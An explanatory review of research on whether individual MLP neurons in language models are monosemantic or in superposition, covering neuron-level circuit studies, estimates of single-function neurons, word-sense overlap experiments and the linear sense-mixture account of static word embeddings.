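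Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the output of the MLP block, after its second matrix has returned the vector to the size of the residual stream, rather than the neurons' activations. The coordinates of that output are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream, whereas the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Circuits in the output coordinates needed about 100 times as many units as circuits of neurons. A better method of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap.

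The researchers also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

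A sparse circuit shows which neurons matter for a given task, but the same neurons may do something else on other texts. In the Dallas example, the neurons' descriptions also don't always match their group names. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" has a description about words ending in "un". Both neurons are understandably related to their group's concept, but neither represents Dallas or Austin on its own, so reading off those concepts would still take several neurons.

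### Cammarata's estimate

In an essay published in October, Cammarata made the much broader claim that most neurons have one main function wherever they are active. The estimate counts "poles", the positive and negative signs of a neuron's activation, instead of neurons. In most current models, a neuron computes two inner products with the incoming vector. It passes one of them, the gate, through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. If the gate is 3 and the other number is −2, the activation is about −5.7. If the gate is −3, SiLU reduces it to about −0.14, and the activation is only 0.28. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active in either direction when its gate is large and positive, depending on the sign of the other number.

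In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, though many also have minor functions close to it. About 7% split their activity between two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative poles separately, even when their functions are unrelated, so the share of neurons with only one function could be well below 90%.

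Cammarata says the figure also depends on whether weak activations count as separate jobs. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Cammarata regards these weak responses as offshoots of one job. The Titanic neuron also seemed to have unrelated jobs, because the tool used to study it considered only the preceding text and missed that the neuron often detects that "boat" is about to come next. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

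Estimates from 2023 were far lower. For the median neuron in the small one-layer model of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the rater could not form any hypothesis and gave a score of 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 interpretable. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 of these neurons, and only 5,203 explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. This test differs from judging whether a pole has one main function, because an explanation may fit the strongest activations and still predict the rest badly. Better tools and newer models probably account for part of the change from 1.7% to 90%, but it is hard to say how much because no one has applied both tests to the same model.

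### The car and the dogs

Cammarata cares less about the percentage than about why things share a neuron. The best-known example of superposition came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector in it whose connections to the next layer spread across a set of dog neurons. In *Zoom In* (2020), they and their co-authors took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among those neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

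Cammarata now considers this a mistake, because no later neuron reads that combination, and interprets the connections as only ordinary generalization and composition. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the shape that the superposition account requires.

Superposition also seemed plausible because almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the difficulty to problems with the architecture, and to weak tools that made the neurons look even less coherent than they were. With architectural improvements that later became common, and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, and the smaller ones had coarser concepts rather than stranger mixtures.

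This seriously weakens the case for the superposition hypothesis as an account of vision models, particularly since it comes from one of the people who introduced the example. But it does not apply to all of the evidence from language models. One neuron that Gurnee and colleagues studied was active for "prime factors" and for a fragment containing "International Coven". Perhaps a chain of small steps connects the two, but someone would have to trace it through training to show that.

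### How many roles a neuron has

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a more systematic study in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, the MLP neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few experts for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert-neuron activations to zero on every pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

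Unrelated topics tend to show up in a neuron's weak activations, so it matters that the model can do without most of them. This result alone is not enough to decide between the two accounts, because the superposition hypothesis also assumes that few features are active at once, and neurons that mix sparse features could be inactive most of the time too.

In a more informative analysis, the researchers traced which earlier components drive each neuron's activation and how later components use its output. They grouped these patterns into modes, or distinct computational roles. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the others. An appendix describes a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare second mode for "tornado", which has the same ending. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but they compare roles before topics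 because responses can look unrelated until one knows what computation they serve.

They also tested their written descriptions of neurons. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy for a specialized neuron, because random text rarely mentions a specific subject such as Colorado. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions work well in the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, where most of its influence lies, and less well elsewhere.

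Transcoders, networks trained to reproduce what an MLP block does using a large set of sparse features, provide independent support. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 transcoders for models from three families. In late layers, nearly half of the active features each tracked a single neuron. The remaining features varied with the random seed used in training, which suggests that they depend partly on the method, but many represented interpretable concepts that no single neuron carried. Single neurons may therefore be good units for describing part of what a late layer computes, while still missing concepts that someone might want to read.

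### One neuron for two Johns

All of these studies look at least partly at what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Only the size and sign of its output can change. If two unrelated inputs activate the neuron with the same sign, its effects on the stream therefore differ only in strength.

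In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens to read these output vectors. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of the neurons involved represent something related to that fact.

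The 1% figure is compatible with neurons that respond to many unrelated things, because it concerns the vectors that neurons add, not the inputs that activate them. A neuron that is active for both legal text and Hebrew script would count as clean if the vector it adds has one readable meaning. For example, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes to two unrelated facts by pushing the model toward the token "John". One prompt is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the opposite of its output vector.

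This neuron is polysemantic in its inputs, but its output is consistently tied to the word "John", whichever John the prompt refers to. The program and the evangelist have little in common besides the name. The lens couldn't reveal a difference between them, because it has only one direction for the token "John" at each layer. The difference may matter little at layer 28 of 32, since the model has presumably already identified which John the prompt is about from other information and only has to produce the right token.

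A neuron of the same kind for "bank" would promote "bank" after a sentence about mortgages and after one about canoes. By Shone and Dunlap's standard, it would contribute a single concept, even though it would not distinguish the word's two senses. A low rate of unrelated outputs therefore helps show which words a neuron promotes, but it is little evidence of whether neurons separate the senses of those words.

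### Replies to the new results

The figure of 92.2% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), reports measurements on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were dense, meaning that they use all their neurons for every token. The group measured how many neurons each model has to keep on each token if loss may rise by the same 2.9%. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

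The number of neurons rose all the same. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, which far outweighs the fall in the share it needs:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
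| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The measurements do not fully support the post's title, because a model that uses 286,000 neurons on a token could still have one job for each of them. They do give reason to doubt that sparsity makes large models easy to read, since a complete account of how a large model processes one token would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. They also bear on premise 3, that few features are active at once. If neurons were the features, the larger models would have many active at once.

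Goodfire studied a mixture-of-experts model, and its researchers left untouched a shared expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the required share to 12%. The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends each expert a preselected set of tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. It plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

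Another objection is about test data. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation of a neuron is most useful when it predicts behavior in unfamiliar situations, and asks which texts Goodfire used. testingthewaters suggests trying patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, random words, malicious prompts, and strange tokens known to make models behave oddly. The post reports no measurements, so it gives no evidence that Goodfire's descriptions fail on such texts.

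The objection should still be taken seriously, because similar descriptions have failed before. Shone and Dunlap mention 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. The compound-word neurons of Gurnee and colleagues also seemed to respond to only one thing until the researchers checked them on a larger sample of text. Tigges and colleagues searched a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which makes a similar failure on ordinary text less likely. But even that corpus may not contain every use of a word. If a rare sense of "bank" is missing, a description based on the corpus cannot show how a neuron responds to that sense.

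### Superposition outside the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical model has something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. All 36,864 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, which makes 48 output vectors per dimension, not counting the embeddings and attention heads. Most of these vectors must overlap, so compression is necessary in the stream. No comparable bottleneck forces features to share neurons within a layer, where the vector has four times as many dimensions as in the stream.

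Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. A layer that reads several overlapping features from the stream already receives some interference. If its neurons also mixed features, they would add more errors, and the next layer would receive both. A network could use some of its neurons to correct such errors, but Linsefors doubts that this would be worthwhile. The last reason is empirical and comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into subcomponents. The MLP blocks use fewer subcomponents than they have neurons, whereas we would expect more if the neurons were in superposition. This evidence depends on whether VPD finds all the parts that matter.

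Evidence for the residual stream half of this view has recently improved. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic, August 2026) describes a trained one-layer model with 4,096 possible tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. When the model spells out ACETYLCHOLINE, it has to predict the final "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output token favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes it measurably worse. The researchers see no reason for the connection except interference between the many useful connections that have to pass through the same narrow stream.

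The other half is less certain. The same researchers treat their model's neurons as polysemantic and replace them with transcoder features before analyzing it. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories, using a wide MLP that lets only a few neurons be active at a time. Its neurons scored 43% higher on an automatic interpretability test than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. When the researchers trained a denser MLP to imitate the sparse one, the compression led to superposition. Neurons can evidently mix features under enough pressure to compress, but Linsefors disputes whether large models are under that much pressure.

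Toy models do not resolve this either. One appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, which would have been a clear case of computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's good performance to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training task. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

### What remains of the premise

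Premise 2's first claim, that there are more features than dimensions, is well supported for the residual stream, where even a simple count of the vectors that write to it shows that they must overlap. But its second claim, that neurons therefore mix features, does not follow. Most neurons can still have one main function when these vectors overlap, and the 2026 results suggest that large models come much closer to this than researchers believed in 2023.

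Single neurons do respond to several things, more often when weakly active than when strongly active. These things are more often related than the standard view implied, but some neurons combine unrelated ones. The number of such neurons depends on the model, the texts, how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single concept, and published studies differ on all four.

This weakens the argument from vectors to senses less than one might expect, since clean neurons would make premise 4 easier to satisfy. If a feature has its own neuron, one can read it without any further method. Clean neurons would not help with premise 5 in the same way, because anyone can read the output of the "John" neuron, but that output still does not distinguish the program from the evangelist.

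## When shared spelling is taken for superposition

Like the "John" neuron, a neuron active for both main senses of "bank" may be responding only to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that this explains much of the overlap that researchers attribute to superposition. They predict that if neurons combined unrelated concepts only to save space, the lender and riverside senses of "bank" would share no more neurons than the concepts of a lender and a violin do. Any extra overlap would have to come from the shared word.

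### Separating a word from its meaning

To measure the extra overlap, the researchers compared pairs of sentences that differed in two ways: whether they contained the same word, and whether the words had the same meaning. For "bank", the four combinations could look like this:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
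| Different word | "bank" (lender) and "lender" | "bank" (lender) and "violin" |

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection of 1960s texts in which annotators labeled words with their senses from WordNet, a dictionary database. The researchers chose 407 nouns and verbs, each with two senses that are far apart in WordNet and at least five sentences per sense. Their results therefore apply more to pairs like the lender and riverside senses of "bank" than to pairs like its lender and building senses. Only 251 of the words had a usable synonym in the collection.

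They tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Seven process text from left to right, and the other two, BERT and ELECTRA, use the context on both sides of a word. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the activations of a layer's MLP neurons at the chosen word. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations in each pair and summarized the results in a lexical contribution ratio:

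R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. The difference, 0.041, is the numerator of the reported ratio of 0.45, so the denominator is about 0.091.

The researchers assume that sharing a word adds some amount w to the similarity and that sharing a meaning adds an amount m, so R = (w − m)/(w + m). Here w − m is 0.041 and w + m is 0.091, so w is 0.066 and m is 0.025. The word therefore accounts for about 73% of the range, though R is easily misread as putting it at 45%. A ratio of zero would mean that word and meaning matter equally. The researchers checked their assumption and found departures of less than 0.04 in every model, which is small on a scale from 0 to 1 but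 could matter when the whole range is 0.091.

### Is the overlap inherited?

Sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning in all nine models. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, where the word would still account for about 65% of the range. Three models showed the same pattern when tested on 20 ambiguous nouns in Wikipedia sentences. The paper calls the two sets of results a close match, but on the Wikipedia text GPT-2's ratio started at 0.98 and fell no further than 0.57. The direction of the effect seems robust, but its size depends heavily on the words and texts.

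The comparison also slightly favors the word. Two occurrences of "bank" match exactly in form, whereas synonyms rarely match exactly in meaning.

A more serious question is where the overlap comes from. Every "bank" starts from the same static embedding, so some similarity between the neurons' later activations is unsurprising. Ait Hou and Hwa say that the effect is not merely inherited from the embeddings. As a control, they calculated the same ratio from the embeddings alone and looked for layers where the neurons' ratio was higher. These are the results for six of the models:

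| Model | Embeddings | First layer | Lowest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

This only weakly supports their claim. The neurons exceed the embeddings only in the first layer of left-to-right models. GPT-2's margin there is 0.02, and its ratio drops to 0.63 by the second layer. The simplest interpretation is that the shared embedding enters the residual stream and context gradually reduces its influence.

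The control also shows that a layer can have a ratio below 1 without distinguishing senses at all. A static embedding contains no information about which sense a particular occurrence has, but its ratio is below 1 because synonyms have more similar embeddings than unrelated words do. With invented similarities of 1 for the same word, 0.43 for synonyms and 0.2 for unrelated words, the ratio is (1 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.71.

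A falling ratio does not prove inheritance either, because neurons in later layers might detect the word again. A better test would be to remove the original embedding from the residual stream at a later layer and measure how much of the overlap disappears.

### Sense-blind and sense-selective neurons

The ratio describes whole layers. To classify individual neurons, the researchers used Cohen's d, which is the difference between a neuron's average activations for the two senses of a word, divided by the typical spread within a sense. They called a neuron sense-selective if d was above 2, and sense-blind if d was below 0.5 and the neuron was more active than the median. In GPT-2, BERT and ELECTRA, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer were sense-selective. The highest figure they mention is 1.8%, in the first layer of Pythia-1B.

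These shares are low partly because the cutoff is strict. By the usual convention, a d of 0.8 is already large. If activations follow a normal distribution, a single neuron with a d of 2 can identify the sense correctly 84% of the time, and one with a d of 0.5 can do so 60% of the time. But 16 neurons with a d of 0.5 would together be as informative as one with a d of 2 if their errors were independent. A layer could therefore carry plenty of information about senses without containing any sense-selective neurons.

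Small samples cause the opposite problem. The words averaged about ten sentences per sense, but some had only five. If no neurons distinguished the senses, about 1.3% would still pass the limit by chance with five sentences per sense, compared with only about 0.03% with ten. For the words with the fewest sentences, many of the neurons counted as selective could be noise.

The researchers then trained probes to identify the sense from each group of neurons, leaving out one sentence at a time for testing. Accuracy was 91.1% for selective neurons, 68.9% for random neurons and 41.9% for blind neurons. Probes on all three groups identified the word itself about 85% of the time.

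The paper describes 41.9% as near chance, but guessing between two equally common senses should give 50%. Leave-one-out cross-validation probably contributes to the low score. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2025) shows that leaving out one example makes its class slightly rarer in the training data, which tends to push the prediction toward the wrong answer.

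Choosing neurons because their average activations don't differ between the two senses can make this worse. Suppose a neuron's activations are 1 and 3 for the lender and 0 and 4 for the riverside, so both averages are 2. If the 3 is held out, the lender average drops to 1, and the 3 is closer to the riverside average. The same happens when any of the other values is held out, so a classifier that picks the nearer average gets all four wrong.

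The 91.1% may be too high for a related reason. If the researchers picked the selective neurons using all the sentences, the sentence left out for testing had already influenced the choice. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification*, a study of cancer detection, cites an experiment in which this kind of mistake produced perfect classification of fake data.

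The results were less dramatic in a separate experiment on the 20 Wikipedia nouns. Disambiguation accuracy was 89.8% with the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons, 88.3% with all neurons and 83.6% with the blind ones. Using only the selective neurons therefore improved accuracy by just 1.5 percentage points over using all of them. Some of the blind neurons' accuracy may come from guessing a word's most common sense. Even so, "sense-blind" seems to describe these neurons better individually than as a group.

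Form detectors are neurons that respond consistently to one word and more strongly to it than to other words. The researchers also identified them without using sense labels. In GPT-2, 67.3% of the detectors found this way were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective. This check is less independent than it appears, because a neuron whose activation changes a lot between senses will score poorly on consistency.

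### Disambiguating words that come too late

In a left-to-right model, a neuron may respond the same way to both senses of "bank" because the words that would distinguish them come later. For example, *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares four uses of "bank" in a short story using independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which activations deviate most from a normal distribution.

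The last sentence mentions a bank with counters and vaults, then "a bank of earth". GPT-2's hidden state at this final "bank" still has strong financial components. A human annotator would label it as a riverbank, but the model has to process the word before it reaches "of earth". In an earlier sentence, someone sits on a "grassy bank" after a river is mentioned, and a component for water is among the strongest by the ninth layer.

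Ait Hou and Hwa use sense labels that annotators assigned after seeing the whole sentence. They would therefore count a neuron that responds the same way to "bank" the financial institution and "bank" the slope of earth as insensitive to word sense, even if its response was reasonable given the text up to that word.

BERT and ELECTRA have access to later words, so comparing them with GPT-2 gives a rough estimate of how much missing later context matters. Averaged over layers, the lexical contribution ratio is 0.40 in both, compared with 0.48 in GPT-2. All three models have about the same share of sense-selective neurons. Missing context therefore probably explains some of the effect but not most of it. The comparison is imperfect because the models also differ in training.

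Experiments that give left-to-right models access to later words have had mixed results. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) proposes entering a text twice, so that the model has already processed the whole text when it reaches the second copy. In *Retrieval Backward Attention without Additional Training*, Duan, Shang and colleagues (2025) tried this on Chinese words with several senses. Repetition alone made the word vectors worse, but adding information from the vectors at later positions improved them considerably. The improvement could mean that the missing context matters after all, or just that the vectors of neighboring words help to identify a sense.

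In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested Llama models that other researchers had trained to use attention in both directions. On a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, a model with 1.3 billion parameters did worse after this change, while one with 7 billion did better. In another test, the smaller model became better at using later words but worse at using earlier ones.

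Later words also seem to matter more for some words than for others. *RSD* (2026) compared GPT-2's hidden state at a word with its state at the end of the sentence. For "make", "break" and "give", the state at the word already reflected whether two uses had the same sense. For "drive" and "stay", the state at the end reflected this better, though there were few examples, and for "play" neither state reflected it well. Ait Hou and Hwa found no significant relationship between their ratio and a word's position, but position is a poor guide to whether the words that determine its sense come before it. Analyzing only sentences in which they do would be more informative.

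### Removing neurons and editing facts

If sense-selective neurons really matter for meaning, disabling them should harm predictions for one sense more than for the other. The researchers replaced the activations of 142 GPT-2 neurons at a time with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. These are the results for 53 words:

| Neurons replaced | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
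|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

According to the paper, the effects of the selective neurons are 6.6 times as specific to one sense as those of the blind neurons. But random neurons changed the perplexity for sense A by 0.64, more than the neurons selective for sense A did. Only the 2.62 increase for sense B clearly stands out.

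Another measure compared the model's whole output distribution before and after the change. Selective neurons affected this distribution three to five times as much as blind or random ones in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 or 13 billion. The absolute changes were tiny. A more convincing result came from GPT-2's accuracy at predicting words that fit the intended sense, which started at 73%. Removing selective neurons lowered it by eight percentage points, while removing blind neurons lowered it by less than one.

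The last practical test used ROME, which edits the weights of an MLP block to change what a model predicts. The aim was to change a prediction for one sense of a word without disturbing the other. Restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). Editing only blind neurons gave a score of 0.512, barely below the standard method.

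The researchers also tried to remove the effect of word form directly. For each of 62 words, they subtracted a synonym's average activations from the word's, then extracted the main directions from the differences. Removing 20 of these directions from GPT-2's activations reduced the gap between same-word and synonym similarity from 0.119 to 0.047, a fall of about 61%. The 37–51% in the paper is the fall in the ratio, not in the gap. With 50 directions removed, synonyms became more similar to each other than different senses of the same word were.

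The researchers conclude that the effect occupies a small part of the activation space. However, 62 difference vectors span at most 62 dimensions, so removing 50 directions would almost inevitably make those particular words resemble their synonyms. The paper also reports that same-word similarity rose and synonym similarity fell, which would have widened the gap, so the figures fit only if those signs are reversed. A test on words not used to find the directions would be stronger evidence.

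### Sense-blind features in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate what neurons mix, but Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18–36% of the features active for a word were sense-blind, depending on the model and layer. When the GPT-2 dictionary was increased from about 32,000 to 128,000 features, this share rose in four of the five layers they examined and fell in one. If a word's two senses shared features because the dictionary was too small, a dictionary four times as large should have separated some of them. This is one of the better pieces of evidence that a shortage of space is not the cause.

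These features may not all represent word forms. The researchers' main example, feature 5132 in layer 8, is active on 47.5% of all inputs and responds about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". These words have no form in common, so the feature cannot be identifying any one of them, although the researchers say it encodes lexical form.

Feature 5132 may have nothing to do with words and may instead track something like position in the text. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the two most frequently active features in the same layer of the same model always tracked position, one becoming stronger later in the text and the other earlier. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that similar features in Google's Gemma 2 2B tracked position, part of speech and the current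 topic, among other things. A position feature would be sense-blind for every word, so the 18–36% is better read as an upper limit on the share of word-form features.

An autoencoder can work correctly and still learn a feature for the word "bank" in all its senses, because the word is part of what the hidden state represents. A feature that responded only to that word would be monosemantic, though it would be the wrong feature for someone looking for the financial sense.

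### Overlap that spelling does not explain

The study gives good reason not to count every neuron that is active for both senses of "bank" as evidence of superposition, but it provides much less evidence about how common superposition is. If neurons combine unrelated concepts, unrelated words such as "bank" and "violin" should overlap. The ratio uses that overlap as its zero point, so two models in which unrelated words had similarities of 0.05 and 0.5 could have the same ratio.

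Most of the apparent polysemanticity remains after the researchers correct for word form. Their adjustment to a standard score removed the polysemantic label from between 6.5% and 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that had it. They consider this a conservative estimate because they corrected only for the 50 strongest form detectors per word. They also report that about 57% of the input pairs that activated such neurons shared a word form, but the dataset deliberately contains many sentences for each ambiguous word.

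Word forms can themselves be in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to the word pair "social security" and also to many unrelated phrases. A neuron shown to detect a word may therefore detect other things too.

A model can distinguish two meanings of "bank" even when the vectors for the two occurrences overlap heavily, because a small difference between them can be enough. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) found that the hidden states for two meanings of a word become more similar again in late layers, just where the model's predictions differ most. Swapping hidden states between contexts showed that these similar states still affected the predictions.

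However, that difference may not be specific to the word's sense. *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context* (2021) found that the best models usually distinguished unrelated senses but misrepresented them when the surrounding sentences were similar, because the models relied heavily on context. A neuron that responds to any text about finance would distinguish most uses of "bank" to mean a lender from most uses to mean a riverside, so it could count as sense-selective for "bank" by Ait Hou and Hwa's measure.

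## One fixed vector for a word with several senses

The static embedding of "bank" cannot show which sense a particular occurrence has, but it could still contain all of the word's senses at once. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that it does, and that it has a simple form. (This is Sanjeev Arora's group, not the one that studied circuits of neurons.) Their main example is "tie", which can be a garment, a drawn match or a physical act:

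v_tie ≈ α₁v_tie1 + α₂v_tie2 + α₃v_tie3 + …

The weights α are nonnegative. The sense vectors are hypothetical. Training would produce them if someone first labeled every "tie" in the corpus with its sense, making each sense a separate word. A static embedding of this form is a sense mixture.

The paper is about word2vec and GloVe, two older methods that learn one vector per word from the words that occur near it. Both minimize complicated nonlinear functions of these co-occurrences, so it is surprising that their vectors have a simple additive structure.

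### A random walk through topics

The explanation starts from a simplified model of how text comes about. At every point, the text has a small-scale topic, which Arora and colleagues call a discourse and represent as a vector c in the same space as the word vectors. The probability of a word depends on its inner product with c:

Pr(w | c) ∝ exp(c · v_w)

When c points toward clothing, "shoe", "jacket" and "tie" all become likely. The topic drifts slowly, in a random walk, so neighboring words have nearly the same one. The 2018 revision of the paper simplifies this by drawing one c from a normal distribution for each window of n words. The argument then has four steps:

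1. Suppose we know only that a window contains the word w. By Bayes' rule, our best estimate of its topic is v_w multiplied by a fixed matrix.
2. If we can see the whole window, our best estimate is the sum of its word vectors multiplied by another fixed matrix.
3. Averaged over all windows that contain w, the second estimate must equal the first.
4. Rearranging gives v_w ≈ A u_w. Here u_w is the average vector of the words in those windows, and the matrix A is the same for every word.

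The sense mixture follows almost immediately. If 900 of 1,000 windows containing "bank" are about lenders and 100 are about riversides, then u_bank is 0.9 times the lender average plus 0.1 times the riverside average. Multiplying by A preserves this sum, so

v_bank ≈ 0.9 v_lender + 0.1 v_riverside

In general, each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences.

The model draws the words in a window independently once the topic is fixed, so it ignores word order and grammar. It still predicts real vectors well. Arora and colleagues computed context averages from Wikipedia, giving less weight to frequent words, and fitted the matrix A on two-thirds of the vocabulary. For the remaining third, the predicted vectors had an average cosine similarity of up to 0.96 with the GloVe vectors, compared with about 0.58 without A. The matrix mainly shrinks directions associated with very common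 words such as "with" and "the".

### How much weight a rare sense gets

To test the sum itself, one needs words whose sense vectors are known. The researchers made some by merging pairs of unrelated words. They picked two words at random, replaced every occurrence of either with the same invented word, and trained a vector for it. The original words' vectors then served as the sense vectors. These are the average cosine similarities between the trained vectors and the predicted ones, for GloVe and for the researchers' own method, SN:

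| Merged pairs | GloVe | SN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Thirty thousand pairs contain 60,000 words, so even the last row is respectable. Two random vectors in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.06.

In the revised theorem, the weights are the frequencies of the senses, which is how people often summarize the result, as Svozil does for "bank". The first version of the paper came to a different conclusion using pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Suppose "tributary" occurs only with the riverside sense, which makes up 1% of all uses of "bank". Merging the senses doesn't change how many times "tributary" occurs near the word, but it makes the word 100 times as frequent as the riverside sense alone. The PMI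 therefore falls by log 100, or about 4.6, rather than being divided by 100. Vectors fitted to PMI should thus give a rare sense a weight much larger than its frequency.

In early experiments with merged words, the more frequent word had a weight of about 1. The rarer one had a weight of about 1 − 0.5 log₁₀ R, where R is the ratio of their frequencies and is less than about 100. The table compares the two rules for sense vectors that are perpendicular and have length 1:

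| Common to rare | Weights by frequency | Cosine with rare sense | Logarithmic weights | Cosine with rare sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.00 and 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 50 to 1 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 and 0.15 | 0.15 |

The difference matters most for rare senses. At a frequency ratio of 50 to 1, the frequency rule gives the rare sense less overlap with the word's vector than a random vector would typically have, so the sense would be very hard to find. Under the logarithmic rule, it might still be detectable.

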